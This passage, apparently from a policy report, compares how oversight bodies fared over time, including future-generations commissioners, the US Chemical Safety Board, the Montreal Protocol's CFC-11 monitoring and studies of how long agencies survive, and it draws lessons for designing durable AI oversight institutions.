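People not yet born cannot vote, lobby or write to a newspaper, so their interests are even harder to organise than the diffuse interests Olson described. Israel, Hungary and Wales each set up an office to represent future generations.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee. He could initiate bills, according to World Future Council (2016). He could also examine any bill or regulation that might harm future generations and give legislators his opinion (Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017).

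Shoham's power was only advisory, but NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports the World Future Council's argument that it amounted to an informal veto. The commission needed time to prepare an opinion, and a delay near the end of a parliamentary session could keep a bill from passing, so ministers who wanted a quick vote had a reason to bargain with him. This annoyed some of the legislators who would decide whether the commission continued, and they complained about its cost and its interference in their work. His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor.

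Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations had stronger powers. The commissioner could investigate complaints from the public, demand documents, comment on bills and take part in court cases. Environmental groups had campaigned for the post for years before parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term in 2008. His office opposed a planned NATO radar station on a hill above the city of Pécs, which brought it into conflict with the defence ministry. Fülöp has since argued, in an essay for the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, that consumer societies do not want to hear about ecological crises and therefore need an independent voice for future generations.

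In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution. From January 2012 a single ombudsman replaced the four commissioners, and the commissioner for future generations became one of two deputies. The deputy could propose an investigation but not open one alone. Fülöp left in 2012. The government was reducing the number of independent offices that could challenge it. The same reform abolished the separate data protection commissioner, so conflict over particular projects cannot fully explain the change.

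The Welsh office has lasted longest. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner with a seven-year term advises them and reviews their work but cannot block their decisions. Public bodies must publish responses to the commissioner's recommendations, and must follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or find another way to meet the same aim.

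The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticised a plan to spend more than £1 billion on a motorway around Newport, which many businesses wanted. The Welsh government cancelled the road in 2019. Howe's influence on the decision is unclear, since the first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the road's cost and environmental effects as his reasons. Derek Walker succeeded Howe in 2023. Welsh Conservatives have criticised the post as a waste of money, while some campaigners think the Act is too weak. In 2019 a judge refused to let opponents of a school closure use the Act to challenge their council.

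### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board investigates explosions, fires and leaks at industrial plants. Congress created it in 1990 and modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, but it did not begin work until 1998. It has a budget of about $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, according to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. It cannot issue fines or regulations, but companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of its more than 1,000 recommendations.

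In *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, Sherwood (2026) counts six Donald Trump budgets since 2017, all of which proposed abolishing the board. The White House calls it "an unconstitutional independent agency" because the president does not control it directly. It also argues, as OTA's critics did, that the board duplicates the work of larger environmental and workplace safety regulators.

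All three may send people to the same accident, but Jordan Barab, a former workplace safety official, told The Vindicator that the regulators mainly look for broken rules, while the board asks why the accident happened. The cause may be something no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. After a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed postponed maintenance and poor communication between operators. The board also irritated the administration early in 2026 by calling a plan to loosen chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards".

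The board's defenders have included worker advocates, an environmental health group, former board members, and members of Congress whose districts have had accidents. On 26 May 2026 a tank of caustic chemicals ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Within a week the local congresswoman, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who sat on the House committee that handles the board's budget, was urging the administration to fund the investigators. Each serious accident can give the board another such defender. OTA could not gain defenders this way, because no town is visibly harmed when Congress lacks a report.

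Congress had refused all five earlier requests. For fiscal 2026, the House allocated the Chemical Safety Board $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and the two chambers settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The bill passed the Senate 82 to 15 and the House 397 to 28, but it also funded several much larger agencies, so few members were voting with the board in mind.

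The argument over 2027 has followed a similar course. The president proposed $0 for the Chemical Safety Board, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. The House bill would provide $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*, which is less than the board's full budget even after the Longview deaths. On 1 September Congress passed a stopgap bill to keep the government running until 11 December, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill for the board's part of the budget in November.

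Vacancies may be a bigger problem for the board than money. At the end of May only two of its five seats had members, both nominated by President Biden, and Trump had chosen not to fill the others. If he also leaves those two seats empty when their terms end, the board could have a budget and investigators but nobody to approve their findings. Surviving five requests for abolition is also weak evidence that the board will last. An agency with a one-in-ten chance of closing each year would have a 59% chance of surviving five years, but only a 12% chance of surviving twenty.

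### What separated the survivors

All of these offices were founded by law, so that cannot explain which ones survived. They differed more in what it took to stop their work and in whether anyone had to respond to their advice.

| Office | Who had to respond | What it took to end or weaken it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Nobody | Leaving it out of a yearly budget | Closed in 1995 |
| Israeli commission | Nobody formally, though it could delay bills | Not appointing a second commissioner | Ended in 2006 |
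| Hungarian commissioner | Authorities it investigated | A new constitution | Reduced to a deputy in 2012 |
| Welsh commissioner | Public bodies, in a published reply | A new law, or deep budget cuts | Still in office |
| Chemical Safety Board | Two federal regulators, within 180 days | Leaving it out of a yearly budget, or leaving its seats empty | Still open, with three seats empty in May 2026 |

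An office is more vulnerable if politicians must act to keep it open. OTA needed a new budget every year and the Israeli commission needed a new commissioner, so both ended without a repeal. But the Chemical Safety Board also needs a yearly budget and has kept getting one. Hungary's commissioner had the strongest legal position of the five and lost it to a government that could rewrite the constitution. Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes without passing a law, so the institutes started with less legal protection than OTA had.

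Whether other institutions used an office's work explains somewhat better which offices survived. Regulators and companies act on the Chemical Safety Board's findings. In Wales, the auditor general must check whether public bodies are following the 2015 Act, so a second office has a legal reason to pay attention to the commissioner's subject. OTA's work was also useful, but one election could replace its main users.

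An organised constituency seems to help when the opposition is limited. Unions, local legislators and safety advocates have helped save the Chemical Safety Board's budget, while OTA had admirers but little organised support. Hungary's environmental groups were also organised, but they could not stop a government with two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

The quality of an office's work seems to have mattered less to its survival than one might hope. OTA had a good reputation in both parties when it closed. The Chemical Safety Board survived poor management that led its chairman to resign in 2015, after members of both parties called for him to go.

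Offices may also have to trade power for survival. The Israeli and Hungarian offices could obstruct decisions, and they made enemies among the people who controlled their future. OTA had no such power, and many legislators did not miss it after it closed. The Welsh commissioner and the Chemical Safety Board fall in between, since they cannot stop a decision but can make others answer them in public.

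Five cases cannot establish any of this. If a feature had nothing to do with survival and each office had an even chance of having it, it would still match all five outcomes one time in 32. Someone who considered ten such features would have a 27% chance of finding at least one that matched all five. The offices also differ in country, age and purpose, and luck played a part, as the Senate's vote on OTA shows.

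Changes of power could instead explain which offices survived. OTA was closed and the Hungarian commissioner's post was downgraded soon after elections brought in new majorities, whereas the Welsh commissioner's first decade was under governments led by Labour, the party that had created the post. The Chemical Safety Board is a better test because it has survived under presidents and congressional majorities from both parties.

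The choice of cases is also skewed, because more is written about offices that were closed or threatened with closure than about those that quietly survived. The British and German parliaments set up their own technology assessment offices in 1989 and 1990, partly following OTA's example. Both offices give neutral advice, have little public following, and are still operating decades after OTA closed.

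## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Even the advisory offices that survived have roughly the powers they started with. By contrast, governments kept strengthening the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for decades after most people had stopped thinking about it. The treaty originally covered eight substances. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) puts the current number at nearly 100.

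Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys the ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and the "ozone hole" became famous.

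### Tighter rules, less attention

The dates below are for developed countries unless the table says otherwise. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making and using CFCs.

| Meeting | What governments agreed | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1999 | New treaty |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000, and create a fund for developing countries | Adjustment and amendment |
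| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996, and start phasing out HCFCs, an early replacement | Adjustment and amendment |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower the limit on HCFCs | Adjustment |
| Montreal, 2007 | End HCFCs in developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040 | Adjustment |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later replacement, by at least 80% | Amendment |

The fall in public attention is harder to document for the ozone layer than for the banks. In 1989 about half of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about damage to the ozone layer. By 2004 about a third did, although the figure rose and fell in between. Gallup later dropped the question from its yearly list of environmental worries, which suggests its pollsters no longer thought the subject pressing.

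Governments took the largest steps on CFCs in 1990 and 1992, while ozone was still in the news. Concern about climate change helped somewhat with the later steps, since HCFCs and HFCs are also greenhouse gases and many voters cared about warming by 2007. But nobody had to revive public alarm about ozone to strengthen the treaty further.

### How the treaty works in quiet years

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990 (Ozone Secretariat, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Expert panels prepare the evidence for these assessments. Hundreds of scientists contributed to the latest scientific assessment, which is due in full at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. Because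 the timetable is fixed, the subject returns to governments' agenda even when no accident or campaign draws attention to it.

Another panel, which includes many engineers from industry, reports on which uses of the chemicals companies could give up. In the early 1990s it found that many companies could switch sooner than expected. Electronics makers, for example, had used a CFC solvent to clean circuit boards, but learned to use water or skip the cleaning.

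Governments can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers through what it calls an adjustment, which no parliament has to ratify. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Governments try to reach consensus and use a two-thirds vote only as a last resort. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, under a clause reprinted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

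An adjustment can change only a few words of the protocol. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 governments, citing the assessments, lowered the percentage used to set developed countries' HCFC limits from "three point one" to "two point eight". Each country's limit was that percentage of its 1989 CFC use, plus its 1989 HCFC use, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. For a country that had used 100,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs, the limit fell from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800, or by 7%. The change did not depend on voters following it, and few would have.

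Adjustments therefore avoid most of the stages at which opponents can block a new law. A government can still be slow to write the national rules that put an adjustment into effect. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with a country outside the treaty unless that country can show that it keeps to the treaty's limits. A country that stayed out therefore lost most of its suppliers and customers for these chemicals, and it lost more each time another country joined. All 198 possible members now belong to the original treaty, so the restriction applies to almost no country today, but it still deters members from leaving.

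The fourth part of the design is the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined the treaty only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay these costs. The fund also supports government ozone offices in more than 140 countries. Their staff license imports and collect data, so they have a professional reason to keep track of the treaty when nobody else does. They give the treaty a small constituency in nearly every developing country, but their offices depend on regular contributions from abroad.

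### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It disputed Molina and Rowland's theory, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Public interest then faded and further regulation looked unlikely, so around 1980 DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes. It also helped found an industry alliance to oppose new limits.

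In 1986 the alliance accepted the idea of international limits on growth in CFC production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the expense. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that CFCs were causing the ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

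James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, who studied the company's strategy, put more weight on profit. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue and were an old product that many firms could make. Substitutes would be harder to make, and they would sell for more, but only if the law took the cheaper CFCs off the market. An international rule also suited DuPont better than an American one, which would have let its European rivals keep selling CFCs.

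The panel's report more likely prompted DuPont to change its mind that month than profit did. Profit explains why the company could afford to change its mind, but the commercial case was the same on 4 March as on 24 March. The prospect of regulation restarted research into substitutes, so the treaty was not simply a result of their availability. In 1987 DuPont had no replacement in large-scale production for the main uses of CFCs.

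Once chemical companies had built factories to make substitutes for CFCs, they lost a sale with every cylinder of CFCs smuggled in. When smuggling into the United States boomed in the mid-1990s, these companies pressed the government to stop it. The textile mills that had paid to comply with the cotton dust standard merely stopped asking for changes, whereas the chemical companies wanted active enforcement.

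Producers who wanted a strict ban on CFCs defended HCFCs and later HFCs for years, because they now sold those products. A firm with a substitute has a reason to defend the rule against the old product, but it may oppose a rule against the substitute until it has another one to sell.

### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016. After seven years of negotiations, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016 to bring HFCs under the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives the final cuts as 85% by 2036 for developed countries and 80–85% by the mid-2040s for developing ones.

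Industry again had substitutes to sell. Honeywell and Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, held patents on new coolants that warm the climate much less than HFCs. American manufacturers lobbied for the amendment. Congress ordered a national HFC phase-down in December 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

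George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and this case resembles the pattern he described. Indian negotiators had complained for years that the new coolants were expensive and that a few foreign companies owned the patents. The complaint was fair, and buyers of air conditioners pay some of the cost. But the rule reduces a real harm, so under Carpenter and Moss's definition the companies' gain does not make the rule a case of capture.

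Because Kigali is an amendment, members have to ratify it, and 175 of the 198 have done so. A ban on trading HFCs with the others takes effect in 2033. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11 was once standard in insulating foam. Countries had reported making almost none since 2006, and the treaty had ended production for such uses worldwide by 2010. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster and faster.

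In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly. They worked mainly at NOAA, which samples air at remote sites around the world. The concentration had dropped by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017.

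Two observations suggested that new emissions, and not only weaker destruction of CFC-11 in the upper atmosphere, were slowing the gas's decline. First, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Air takes about a year to mix between the two, so new emissions in the north widen the difference. Second, CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, where autumn winds bring industrial pollution from eastern Asia, began to rise and fall along with other industrial gases after 2012.

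Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 to 67,000. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

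Within weeks, reporters from The New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Scientists then analysed measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which lie downwind of eastern China. In May 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise.

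China inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, and those from eastern China returned to their earlier level.

The public could not have noticed the extra CFC-11. It has no smell at such concentrations, it made nobody ill, and its effect on the ozone hole was too small to distinguish from normal yearly changes. NOAA discovered it through routine measurements that it had kept up for decades, mostly without finding anything surprising. Emissions had been rising for more than five years when the paper appeared, and it took less than two more years to find the cause and stop most of the extra emissions.

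The trade group for European makers of the legal substitutes, EFCTC, called for someone to find the sources and deal with them promptly. It also said the extra gas added only about 1% to chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect ozone recovery. Montzka and colleagues had calculated that the gas slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%. Both figures can be right, because the first compares the extra gas with all the chlorine already there and the second compares it with how fast chlorine was falling. The cheating did little damage in a few years but would have done much more over decades.

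### Gaps in the monitoring

Scientists never located the rest of the increase, partly because most of the world has no station close enough to trace emissions to a region. NRDC, an American environmental group, pointed out in 2024 that several regions had no stations. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat (2026) listed ten places where new stations would fill gaps and gave priority to five, in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and South America.

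The sums are small. The trade publication Refindustry reported that $9.25 million was available in 2026 for three pilot projects and $1.8 million for continuous monitoring stations. At their meeting in Kigali that November, governments agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million was new money. The fund had received $965 million for the previous three years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments made no decision on terms for countries that might host new stations because they could not agree.

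At the same meeting, governments agreed, among other savings, to shorten one of the treaty's working meetings by a day and to require reports from the expert committee on foams only every two years. The illegal CFC-11 had been used in foam, though less frequent reports may be reasonable if the committee has little new to say.

There are also unexplained emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to limit and report emissions of the gas. Dulguerov and colleagues report that known sources should have released at most 3,700 tonnes in 2023, but emissions estimated from measurements were about 14,200 tonnes. Governments responded in November by encouraging countries to share their data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

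The separate network that measures ozone itself is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Many of its instruments are old, and a Japanese centre that helped keep those in Asia and the south-west Pacific accurate has closed. Long records matter because the ozone hole's size in a single year can give a misleading picture of recovery. Recovery was on course in both 2025 and 2026, but the size of the hole differed greatly. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes to unusual weather.

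The White House's fiscal 2026 budget proposed closing NOAA's research laboratories, including the one that detected the CFC-11. Congress kept them open, but La (2026), in *Michigan researchers, boaters count on NOAA data. Trump wants to cut $1.3B*, reported another proposed cut in June. It is unclear how much of that cut would come from air sampling.

The treaty has also suffered from drift. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected very little to escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found higher emissions than expected from some of these uses. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that such leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Governments have discussed the exemption but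 not ended it.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

Sceptics of using the treaty as a model say it addressed an unusually easy problem. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, cheap substitutes became available, and everyone could measure the same harm.

The AI industry most closely resembles the CFC industry in its small number of producers. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and they depend on a few makers of specialised chips. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, which nobody could do with a chemical plant. The CFC-11 episode also shows the risk of relying on a short list of known producers, since the new gas came from plants that were not on it.

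The comparison between CFCs and AI is much weaker when it comes to substitutes. People wanted cold food and soft foam and did not care which gas provided them. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the one customers are paying for. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful both to people who repair the software and to people who attack it. Some firms could still gain from strict rules, such as those that sell testing or security, or a developer with better safeguards than its rivals. No safer product today would let a developer give up a dangerous ability and keep the revenue, but CFC substitutes were not ready in 1987 either, so it is too early to rule one out.

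The objection about measurement is also strong. CFC-11 from Shandong reaches Hawaii, where scientists can detect it without China's permission. A dangerous model leaves no comparable trace outside the building where it runs. Governments could count chips or look for large data centres, but those measure computing power rather than danger. An inspector would usually need access to the model itself, which requires either the developer's consent or a law compelling access.

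Military rivalry makes AI even harder to regulate. No government believed that giving up CFCs would make it lose a war, whereas the United States and China both treat AI as a source of military strength. Trade limits and a fund might persuade a country to accept restrictions if it wants AI mainly for its economy, but they would have less effect on a country that fears falling behind an enemy.

The time it takes to detect a violation may matter most. The ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal CFC-11 emissions, but a violation of an AI treaty that went undetected for as long might do its harm before anyone found it.

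## What the cases show about institutional design

Few voters followed the details of oversight in any of the five cases, but the outcomes ranged from closure to decades of growing strength.

| Case | Public attention | Who stayed organised | Design features | Losses | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight since 2023 | Concern level, salience low; alarm grew in 2026 | AI firms, safety groups and donors, state officials | An executive order, institutes without founding laws, state laws, an EU law | Biden's order, parts of the institutes' remits, some EU deadlines | State laws, tests for cyber and weapons risks, EU rules on general-purpose models |
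| US bank regulation | High in 2009, low by 2018, briefly high in 2023 | Banks; later also state attorneys general and a staff union | Laws that left details to agencies; a bureau with separate funding | Strict rules for mid-sized banks, most of the bureau's enforcement | Dodd-Frank's framework, the bureau's legal powers |
| US air safety | High only after crashes | Airlines, manufacturers, unions, victims' families | A separate investigator, public recommendations, confidential reports | Close checks on new aircraft designs | A very low accident rate, pilot training rules |
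| Small advisory offices | Low | Unions and local legislators for the Chemical Safety Board; few for OTA | Yearly budgets, appointed heads, sometimes a duty to reply | OTA, the Israeli commission, the Hungarian commissioner's independence | The Welsh commissioner, the Chemical Safety Board |
| Ozone treaty | Fell after about 1990 | Makers of substitutes, scientists, national ozone offices | Scheduled assessments, quick adjustments, a fund, trade limits, air sampling | Several years of compliance on CFC-11, some monitoring | The phase-outs, later extended to HFCs |

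Most of the cases include both losses and survivals, sometimes under the same law. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, is still in force, although regulators relaxed its Volcker Rule on their own authority. These contrasts suggest which designs work, but five cases are too few to show how often they work. Political scientists have followed much larger samples of American agencies and programmes.

### How long agencies and programmes last

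In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) traced 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding boards that only gave advice. By the end of 1997, 251 (59%) had been terminated. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when a successor did much of the same work, so fewer than 59% disappeared completely. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

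An agency's yearly risk of termination was 67% higher when the sitting president and the president at its creation came from different parties. The risk more than tripled if one party created the agency while controlling both the White House and Congress and the other party later won both. Agencies that Congress created by law faced about half the risk of those that a president or department set up alone.

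In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis later estimated how much insulation lengthens an agency's life. In his model, each feature multiplies the median lifetime by e^β, with β estimated from the data. For a limit on how many board members may belong to one party, β was 1.16, so agencies with such a limit had a median lifetime about 3.2 times (e^1.16) that of otherwise similar ones. The multipliers below come from his coefficients.

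| Feature | Median lifetime multiplied by | Estimated chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by a law | 1.6 | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Exempt from White House budget review | 4.1 | About 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on members from one party | 3.2 | More than doubled |
| Run by a board instead of one head | 0.5 | About a third as high |
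| Regulates an industry | 2.6 | About 48%, against 25% |

Boards did badly without other protection. A board with both fixed terms and a party limit would still outlast an ordinary agency, since the combined factor is 2.4 (0.5 × 1.5 × 3.2). Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because new presidents cannot easily redirect them, so their policies stay closer to what Congress wants and Congress has less reason to abolish them.

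The estimate for fixed terms is imprecise, and no feature guaranteed survival. Congress closed OTA even though it was exempt from White House budget review, as was the National Transportation Safety Board, which still operates. The data also end in 1997. President Trump has since dismissed a consumer bureau director and a safety board member before their terms ended, so fixed terms may now protect less than they did.

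Agencies are probably less insulated from political control where the same parliamentary majority controls the government and can change the law. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every agency in Sweden's central administration between 1960 and 2014 and argues that governments often reorganise agencies to remove insulation that their predecessors created. A later British government could do the same to the AI Security Institute, even if Parliament had given it a founding law.

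Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, also thought that a government agency became less likely to be closed with every year it survived. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 395 agencies and found that the risk of termination starts low, peaks about five years after creation, and then falls. Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional bad news and, because closing it is expensive and hard to reverse, wait until they have seen enough. The timing of the peak is uncertain, with some of their estimates as early as the second year and others closer to the twelfth.

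The British and American AI institutes will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election. If they follow the usual pattern, surviving their first three years is only weak evidence that they will last.

Programmes seem to have a similar period of weakness. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that a federal programme had a 4% to 5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. Programmes that got through the first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* says the data covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and that changes were more common after control of Congress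 switched parties.

At those rates, Congress would alter or end between a third and two-fifths of programmes within ten years, but abolish only about a tenth. Alteration is harder for the public to notice than abolition, and some of it will be erosion. These figures also miss a good deal of erosion. The consumer bureau has almost stopped bringing enforcement cases, yet all of these studies would count it as a survivor.

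### Reforms that create their own defenders

In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) write that policy analysts usually ask whether a bill can pass, but rarely whether it will build support afterwards. They think analysts can often answer the second question in advance, at least roughly. Most AI safety rules have one of the warning signs, because they spread their benefits thinly while imposing large losses on a few organised groups.

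Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. The ones that lasted had changed which groups were organised and what firms had invested in. Airline deregulation in 1978 is a clear example. According to Kelman's summary in *How to sustain reforms* (2008), it eliminated the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system. Competition bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from regulation, and new airlines invested in routes that made sense only without regulation. By the time the public had lost interest, few people with power wanted the old rules back.

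According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a 1988 reform of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, made older people start paying premiums at once for benefits that would come later. They protested, and Congress repealed the law. An AI rule has a similar timing problem, because developers bear its costs from the first day and the public may never know that it prevented an accident.

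Airline deregulation differs from a safety rule because it removed a burden from new firms, but the same process appears in the cotton dust standard, which large mills stopped contesting after they had bought the equipment, and in the ozone treaty. The process also depends on the kind of investment a rule leads firms to make. A developer that has only written a safety policy can drop it quickly, but one that has built secure data centres to meet a legal standard has a reason to want its rivals to build them too.

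Patashnik's later article *Limiting Policy Backlash* argues that party polarisation has made policies with diffuse benefits more vulnerable. He also told the Niskanen Center that laws passed with votes from only one party are repealed more often, whatever the size of the majority. An AI law with a narrow bipartisan majority might therefore last longer than a stronger one that every Democrat supports and every Republican opposes.

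### Earmarked money and scheduled tests

Separate funding protects a body from small yearly cuts that few people would notice. It kept the consumer bureau's money out of the congressional budget for about fourteen years, but it gave little protection once the bureau's own director declined to ask for the money.

The Dutch flood-protection programme combines earmarked money with a legal duty to test flood defences regularly. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in 1953, the government spent decades building dams and barriers along the coast. The rivers got less attention. Work on the river dykes slowed as residents objected to losing houses and scenery, until high water in early 1995 forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. Since 1996 the law has required managers of the main flood defences to test them at fixed intervals, originally every five years and now every twelve.

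These tests reveal weaknesses before a flood occurs. In 2011 about a third of the main defences did not meet the legal standard. The following year the government created a Delta Fund, whose spending is planned more than a decade ahead, and a Delta Commissioner, who proposes a programme of work each year. Regional water boards, which levy their own taxes and hold their own elections, pay half the cost of strengthening the main dykes. The aim is that by 2050 everyone living behind those dykes will have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

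The OECD found in 2014 that Dutch people largely took their flood protection for granted, so the programme does not seem to depend on public worry. However, Parliament still votes on the fund, and rising costs have put the 2050 target in doubt. The Dutch record may overstate how well earmarked money would work for AI, because no industry profits from weak dykes.

Scheduled review helped the ozone treaty in the same way, by bringing the subject back when nothing had gone wrong. Officials can neglect these reviews, however, as the Federal Aviation Administration seems to have done with its yearly reviews of helicopter routes. The default when nobody acts also matters. The ozone treaty's existing limits stay in force unless governments change them, whereas a body under a "sunset" law closes unless legislators renew it. A body with a 90% chance of renewal each time would have only a 53% chance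 of getting through six renewals.

A milder version is under discussion in the United States. National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* supports a bill under which a bipartisan commission would review selected agencies and recommend keeping, reorganising or eliminating them. Such reviews can expose a body that is no longer useful, but they also give an industry a regular opportunity to seek the abolition of a body it has long disliked.

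### Investigators and routine monitoring

An independent investigator keeps a public record of what others failed to do. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to act, but recipients carry out most of its recommendations. The weakness of this design is that an investigation usually starts only after an accident, which was too late for the 737 MAX. Investigators also need board members to approve their findings, and a president can leave those seats empty.

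Routine monitoring can find trouble before anyone is hurt. Air samples revealed the illegal CFC-11 because scientists had kept taking them through decades of unremarkable results. Monitoring depends less on public attention than the other design features do, but its budget is easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong for years, and the data help only if someone with authority uses them. Before the collision near Washington, the Federal Aviation Administration had radar data on helicopters passing close to aeroplanes there, but did not use the data to track the danger.

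### People and firms with a stake

Organised families of victims can watch over one rule for longer than most legislators stay in office. The families of flight 3407 have defended the pilot training law since 2010. They understandably concentrate on what killed their relatives, so other dangers can go unwatched. Supporters of AI oversight also cannot plan on having such a group, since it forms only after the harm has happened.

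Firms that profit from a rule are the best-resourced defenders it can have. Makers of CFC substitutes wanted the ban on CFCs enforced, but they also defended the substitutes they were selling. A company will usually defend the part of a rule that earns it money, and may oppose the next improvement to the rule.

When authority is spread over several governments, opponents have to win more than once. American states passed AI laws while the federal government was cutting back, and state attorneys general sued to keep the consumer bureau funded. The weakness is that Congress can preempt state laws, as it did with Vermont's food labels and as the House voted to do with state AI laws.

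### The right to sue: the Clean Air Act

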